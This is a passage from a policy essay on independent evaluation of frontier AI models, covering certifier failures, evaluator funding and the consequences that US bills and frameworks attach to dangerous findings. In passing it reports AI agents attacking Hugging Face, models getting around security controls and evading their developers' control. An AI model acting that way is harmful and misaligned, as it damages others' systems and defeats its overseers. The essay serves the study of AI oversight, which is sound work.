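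The failure at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker, had a different main cause. PIP filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system, but it announced its visits, and PIP hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or examine the maker's business records, unless it had evidence that something might be wrong.

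TÜV Rheinland mostly failed to see the fraud, unlike Andersen, which had reason to ignore what it could see. PIP chose and paid its certifier, so money may have played some part. But a publicly funded certifier that read the same documents and announced the same visits would also have missed the silicone. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that gives the evaluator one version of Heron and releases another. Whoever pays the evaluator, the remedy is to compare the tested weights with the released ones without warning the developer.

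The PIP case is awkward for Koivula and Tlaie, who hold up Germany's TÜV organisations as a model for AI. These began after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865 and local business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. A boiler inspector examines the boiler itself, but TÜV Rheinland's job at PIP was largely to check procedures. An AI auditor who reads only a developer's safety framework would be in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland.

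### When does competition lower standards?

In a regulatory market, private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency while government holds quality steady. For frontier models, leniency could be worth far more to a developer than a lower fee. Suppose an unexpected two-month delay would cost Heron's developer $2 billion. One accredited evaluator has a 30% chance of reporting a problem that causes such a delay, and another has a 10% chance. Choosing the lenient one saves the developer an average of $400 million, so the strict evaluator would lose the contract even if it offered to work for free.

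Developers have some reason to choose a good evaluator, because a disaster could ruin them. But they get all the revenue from an early release, while the public would bear much of the damage from an attack.

A developer could also hire several evaluators and publish the report it likes best. If a competent evaluator misses Heron's dangerous skill 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of three independent evaluators misses it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. An accreditor could prevent this by making evaluators register each job before they start and file every result, including those from jobs the developer cancels.

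Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit rating agencies that bears on repeat work. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Reputation does a little to keep auditors accurate. Even in Gujarat's old market, some evidence suggested that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. A market with a few large firms can also encourage better work, since each firm has more to lose from a scandal. But Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that even a very concentrated market doesn't keep reports reliable without public oversight.

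Whether competition improves evaluations depends mainly on who chooses the evaluator and what they can see. If the developer chooses and the accreditor enforces only a minimum standard, evaluators have little reason to exceed it. If the accreditor assigns the work and gives more of it to teams that find more planted skills, evaluators have to improve their methods to win more work. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, told CNBC that evaluators without government oversight might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to please the large developers. Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, but licensing only partly solves this problem if developers can still pick the most lenient licensed IVO.

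### A small and suddenly richer sector

METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since donors may pay commitments over several years.

Private investors are funding evaluators too. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of professional work, raised $40 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $400 million. The company says its revenue has grown eightfold compared with all of 2025, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. CNBC reports that its staff grew from eight to roughly 30 during the year. Krishnan (2026), the company's chief executive, argues in the funding announcement, *Series A*, that developers are improving models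 faster than others can build tests for them.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has also raised $40 million. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* says that 11 recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, name Gray Swan as a security evaluator. The company plans to use some of the money to strengthen its relationships with frontier developers, which is a normal goal for a supplier but an uncomfortable one for an independent evaluator.

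This money won't quickly produce many evaluators for the most dangerous capabilities. Vals AI mostly measures how well models do useful jobs, and a team that can test a model on legal or financial work can't necessarily judge its advice on viruses. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the system is "not robust enough right now". With so few qualified groups, a strict conflict-of-interest rule can leave nobody to do the work. Suppose a field had four qualified teams. If two had staff with shares in Heron's developer and a third had sold the developer safeguards, only one could accept the job.

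### Who else could pay?

| Source of money | Who would choose the evaluator | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's fee | The developer | Leniency is worth more to the developer than good work |
| A levy on all developers | An independent fund | If developers control the fund, evaluators depend on the whole industry instead of one company |
| The developer's fee, with state assignment | Public officials | Officials may lack the knowledge to match evaluators to models |
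| Philanthropy | The evaluator and its donors | Donors answer to nobody and can leave at any time |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer loses only what its policy covers, however large the disaster |
| Taxes, with government testing | A public agency | Governments have their own interest in the result |

Developer fees are the quickest funding to arrange. Anthropic pays directly for its embedded evaluators from Accenture because it considers the work urgent, but it has said publicly that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". The AI Evaluator Forum's condition that no payment depend on the findings rules out the most blatant abuse, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator next time.

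Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million from each company, so five companies would supply $50 million to $250 million a year. Sixty evaluations at 80 working days each would need about 22 full-time people, who would cost $11 million at an assumed $500,000 per person. If each evaluation also used $400,000 of computing, as METR's investigation at OpenAI did, that would add $24 million, for a total of $35 million. Even the lower estimate of $50 million would cover this basic work and leave money for new tests.

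The levy should count rented computing as well as capital spending, though, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company has little capital spending of its own and might otherwise pay almost nothing. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum to help start the fund, which an independent non-profit would run. Since the forum is an association of frontier developers, it should have no say in who gets the work.

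California's experts suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to developers, so that a developer would pay its evaluator but not choose it. The officials making the assignments would need to know what each team is good at, because a badly matched evaluator could miss a danger that the developer's own choice would have found. An accreditor with records from proficiency tests could match evaluators to developers better than a general government office could.

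Philanthropic funding has let METR refuse developers' money, and it can pay for work that no official would think to commission. But Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small to support a whole sector. Donors who give because they fear AI may also prefer evaluators who share that fear, and a developer that received a bad report would accuse the evaluator of this bias.

Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate findings, at least for ordinary losses. The boiler inspectors of the 1860s could learn from frequent accidents. The incentive is weak for a rare disaster. Suppose Heron has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its developer's policy pays at most $1 billion. A $5 million evaluation that halved the chance would save the public an average of $50 million a year but save the insurer only $500,000, so an insurer concerned only with its own costs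 wouldn't buy it.

Government testing removes the commercial pressure and gives testers access to classified knowledge. But a government may want its country's companies to win a technological race, may use their models in its own agencies, or may dislike a particular company's leaders. Its testers also depend on politicians for their budgets. Government laboratories would be most useful for work that requires classified knowledge and for repeating a sample of private evaluations.

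The best arrangement is probably a compulsory levy on developers, with the accreditor assigning routine evaluations and paying for them from the proceeds. Developers could still hire any firm they liked for extra advice, as long as that firm stayed out of their official evaluations for a few years. Philanthropists could fund groups that criticise the whole system, including the accreditor. A levy would need a law, but developers that already say they want pooled funding could start without one by paying into an independent fund and giving up the right to choose who spends it.

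## What should follow when an evaluator finds a threshold crossed?

Even an evaluator under no pressure can only report what it found. Someone else has to decide what happens to the model, and as of early December 2026, Congress hadn't settled who. Proposals range from nonbinding government tests to giving a cabinet secretary the power to shut a model down.

### From publication to shutdown

The table puts six possible consequences in order of force and suggests who might decide on each.

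| Consequence | Who decides | What should trigger it | How the developer could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The evaluator | Any completed evaluation | Ask for corrections and redactions, with the accreditor settling disputes |
| Notice to government | Nobody, because it is automatic | A result that crosses the threshold or can't rule it out | Attach a reply |
| Required safeguards | The standards body, in advance | The same result | Ask the accreditor to have a second evaluator repeat the test |
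| Delayed release | An agency, for a fixed period | Safeguards that haven't passed their tests | Fix the fault and ask for a retest |
| Court-ordered suspension | A judge, at the agency's request | Strong evidence that a model is seriously dangerous | Present its own evidence, then appeal |
| Shutdown by an agency | A senior official | A danger too urgent for a court hearing | A hearing within days, then a court |

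Stronger measures need stronger evidence because imposing them by mistake costs more. Suppose Heron, the invented model, earns $1 billion a month, or about $33 million a day. A two-week suspension would cost about $470 million. If the feared attack would do $10 billion of damage, the suspension is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that attack by at least 4.7 percentage points. Restricting Heron's hacking skills to vetted defenders for two weeks might cost 5% of revenue, or $23 million, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by at least about 0.23 percentage points. Lost revenue overstates the cost to society, since many customers would switch to another model, but the suspension would still cost far more than the restriction.

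A developer should keep its precautions in place while it contests a finding, because otherwise it could appeal just to release on time.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for three years to fund it. The draft already included licensed IVOs, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its sponsors split most of it into 11 bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, according to Saxena's (2026) *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

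Under the U.S. House text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs to judge whether the largest developers adequately mitigate catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

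The IVO would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would have seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

But the Act doesn't clearly require the developer to follow the recommendations. The government could seek up to $1 million a day from a developer that failed to hire an IVO, withheld access or didn't respond to a report. A developer that responded honestly but declined to act would seem to break none of those rules. Commerce might close this gap, because the Act requires it to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". Developers would also have to follow their own published frameworks, so if Heron's developer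 had promised to hold back an unsafe model, the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the promise.

Fathom (2026), which welcomed the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. That seems the most important change, because the Act's strongest power applies only when a catastrophe is imminent.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use:

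1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
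4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

Courts could hear only constitutional claims before a final order. Heron's developer could therefore lose 45 days of revenue, about $1.5 billion, before a judge looked at the evidence. The Secretary could also choose the officer who runs the hearing. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice.

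The order could bar only certain users or uses rather than require a full shutdown, or it could apply only until the developer adds a specified safeguard. It would normally also cover later versions of the model, so that a developer could not avoid the order by making a small change and renaming the model.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, less than a third of what Heron earns in a day. The threat of a court injunction and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably matter more. Anthropic proposes civil penalties that rise with global revenue, which would work better against the richest companies.

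The Act also gives IVOs a reason to document the problems they find. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified lacked adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix the developer failed to make. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct. That immunity doesn't obviously cover a developer's claim that a false alarm cost it a billion dollars, so a cautious IVO might still hesitate to refer a borderline case.

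### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 offers lawmakers several ways to block or deter dangerous models. An independent evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report and state whether it disagreed. An agency could act if the developer skipped a required evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked the time or access to evaluate properly, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

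The second and third grounds are useful because they don't require anyone to prove that the model is dangerous. A developer that gave its evaluator four days could face a penalty for that alone.

Anthropic later turned its ideas into a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and notify it of an "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, but Business Today reports that the department couldn't suspend it on its own.

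The draft bill looks much narrower than the framework. As reported, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Under the framework, the government could also block a model over a significant risk that wasn't imminent, or over a badly run evaluation. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

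### NSA review and CAISI tests

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make the National Security Agency (NSA) the evaluator. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

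Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is right about some classified work, but the NSA isn't obviously suited to judging whether a model would help a novice in a biology laboratory. It could reasonably use accredited evaluators for that assessment.

OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would also make government testing compulsory, but CAISI would do the testing and could not "approve or block deployments" (quoted by Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). CAISI would recommend safeguards, and developers that failed to meet their safety obligations would face unspecified "accountability mechanisms". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that policymakers would still have to create most of what the system needs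 to work, including its threshold definitions.

On 9 September, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked for further measures. According to Stanciuc, it called for mandatory monitoring for misalignment, prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment. A gate implies that someone can block deployment, which goes beyond the June blueprint, but the request doesn't specify who. Because the gates would evaluate alignment, a well-behaved model with dangerous hacking skills might pass them.

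### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The arrangements in force in early December were voluntary. Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June, directs agencies to build a classified test of cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists, participating developers whose models meet the secret threshold are asked to give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing those models to "trusted partners", and no public criteria define who those partners are. MeriTalk reports that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. In the White House Accord of September, six companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but a voluntary promise gives nobody the power to act on the findings.

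The government nevertheless forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that the administration revoked public access to Fable because of security fears, and that OpenAI then appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

Ball, a former White House staffer who notes that his post doesn't represent OpenAI's views, calls this a de facto licensing system. He argues that officials would refuse every request until they had a safety standard. He also points out that developers improve a model's safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use it, which they can't do while it is off the market.

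The government may have been right about the danger, and Ball himself considers the security concerns legitimate. But without a published standard, outsiders couldn't check its judgement, Anthropic had no clear list of faults to fix, and OpenAI couldn't predict whether its own model would be treated the same way. The administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so a published threshold and test result would also have helped it show that the June suspension was about the model.

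The FRONTIER Act would have improved some of this. An order would have to state where the danger came from, anything the developer could do about it, and when the restriction would end. Congress would get a copy within three days. The Act would also forbid any other federal action, even by the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, although officials might cite a different reason. But a three-week suspension would fit within the 45 days of a provisional order, so no ordinary court challenge would be possible. The public might not see the order either, because the Act requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

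Compulsory review doesn't have to work as badly as Ball describes. Gottheimer's bill is much closer to overt licensing than the executive order is, but its deadline lets a developer plan, and the developer can release the model if the NSA hasn't responded by then. The drawback is that an overloaded NSA could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. One solution would be to allow release by default only when an accredited evaluator has already found the model below the threshold.

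### One finding under seven schemes

Suppose that ten days before Heron's planned release, an evaluator finds that the model can take over a well-defended simulated company network. Heron's safeguards block 38 of 40 attempts to misuse this skill. The developer says it has fixed the fault that let the other two through, but nobody has tested the fix. The evaluator considers the danger serious but has no evidence that an attack is imminent.

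| Scheme | What happens next | Can the developer release Heron on day 10? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The developer decides what to do about the finding | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | If Heron meets the secret threshold, the government asks for up to 30 days' access | Formally yes, but the Fable case suggests officials might intervene |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | CAISI recommends testing the fix | Yes |
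| FRONTIER Act | The IVO reports to Commerce and the developer within seven days | Probably, unless Commerce decides that the risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's framework | The evaluator publishes its disagreement, and an agency can seek penalties | Probably, but it risks fines or a ban on its next model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The evaluator has no duty to give 72-hour notice | Yes |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA reviews Heron for 30 to 60 days | Only if the review is over and the developer has followed the recommendations, or the NSA has missed its deadline |

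The FRONTIER Act's timetable is too slow for this case. Suppose the IVO's last regular report found the developer's safeguards adequate. The new result would require a supplemental report by day 7. The developer would have until day 14 to respond, and the IVO until day 21 to give its opinion on the response. Both documents would reach the Under Secretary by day 28, when Heron would have been on sale for 18 days. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish a supplemental report. The developer would have to publish its own account of Heron's risk assessments at release, but the public might wait months for the IVO's view.

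If the evaluator instead judged a catastrophe imminent, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both require notice within 72 hours, leaving a week before release. The Secretary could issue an order under the FRONTIER Act within that week. A judge could probably also act if Commerce filed quickly, since American courts can grant temporary restraining orders within days.

Only the NSA review would reliably delay Heron in the original case, and it might take two months to settle a question that needs perhaps a week of testing. A better rule, which none of the seven schemes includes, would automatically hold the release until an evaluator had tested the fix, for up to 14 days. If the fix worked, Heron would launch a little late. If it failed, the agency could extend the delay, and the developer could ask the accreditor for a second evaluator.

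### Is the harm threshold too high?

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use the same figures, $1 billion or 50 people, which closely follow those in California's SB 53. Figures this high make sense for a shutdown, because stopping a model can disrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on it, and a low threshold would let officials punish a company they disliked over a minor fault.

But a model can do enormous damage through many smaller incidents. If criminals used Heron for 100 attacks that each cost a company $50 million, the total would be $5 billion, yet no single attack would come close to the FRONTIER Act's figure. Business Today notes that none of the recent incidents involving AI agents caused mass casualties or billions of dollars of damage. If lawmakers had made that level of harm the trigger for every consequence, they would have had no power to respond to the Hugging Face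 attack when they learned of it.

The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle than the figures. An evaluator can measure what Heron can do, but usually doesn't know whether anyone plans to use it in an attack. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that could cover any model that poses a material risk of catastrophe today, even if nobody expects an attack soon. A court might well prefer the narrower, ordinary meaning of "imminent". Congress should specify which meaning applies in the text, because it determines whether the power covers dangerous models in general or only emergencies.

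Some proposals would have the government intervene even later. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act, under which the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. That would be a useful reserve power, but the Secretary could not use it to act on an evaluator's warning before such an incident occurred.

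Whether an official or a judge should have the final say depends on which mistake seems worse. An official can act within hours, which matters if agents are spreading through other companies' networks, but the Fable case shows how little an official may have to explain. A judge is harder to pressure but may know nothing about AI and would rely on each side's experts. Anthropic's framework suggests a compromise in which an agency's emergency measure takes effect at once and ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. Seven days would be reasonable. California's experts recommended something similar for their proposed shutdown power.

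### Preemption of state law

Each of the main federal frameworks would also preempt (override) some state laws. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the act's targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

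A single standard would spare developers from undergoing similar audits under several laws. But Congress could replace state laws with a federal one that nobody enforces. Mowshowitz worries about this in his response to OpenAI's blueprint, which proposes federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. He also fears Congress might never return to the subject. The Great American AI Act draft would have limited its preemption to three years unless Congress renewed it, but the FRONTIER Act has no such limit.

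The FRONTIER Act's text has two further problems. First, its ban on state rules has no start date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks, and the largest would have a year from the first suitable IVO licence to hire an IVO. Second, the ban doesn't clearly cover existing state laws. It refers to "new substantive obligations", so a court might spare existing laws, though the sponsors evidently intend otherwise. If courts applied the ban to them, California would have to stop enforcing SB 53's framework rules up to a year before the federal version began.

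The ban also covers disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, but apparently not orders to stop a model. California might therefore still be able to create a shutdown power, but not to require the independent assessments it would use to decide when to shut a model down.

Anthropic wrote in June that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal system was at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework. According to Business Today, Anthropic's draft bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The draft probably does not meet Anthropic's condition, because it gives the government fewer grounds for blocking a model than the framework does.

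A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid most of these problems. Companies would sometimes face more than one set of rules, but they could reuse the same evaluation if states accepted the federal tests and added only what was missing. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

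### Where the proposals stood in early December

| Proposal | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of 4 June, later split up. None of the resulting bills had reached the House floor by 17 September |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced on 23 July and sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, and Trahan was rewriting it |
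| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic was showing it to lawmakers in October |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced on 10 November and sent to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees |
| OpenAI's June blueprint and September request | Policy proposals, not bills |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force since 2 June |
| White House Accord | Signed in late September, voluntary |

The FRONTIER Act had been moving slowly even before the November elections. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to amend it in September and add containment rules. In mid-September, Obernolte still hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package. The House Democratic Commission on AI had opposed the earlier draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's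 *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that don't become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI down, could still veto what they pass. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member votes, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
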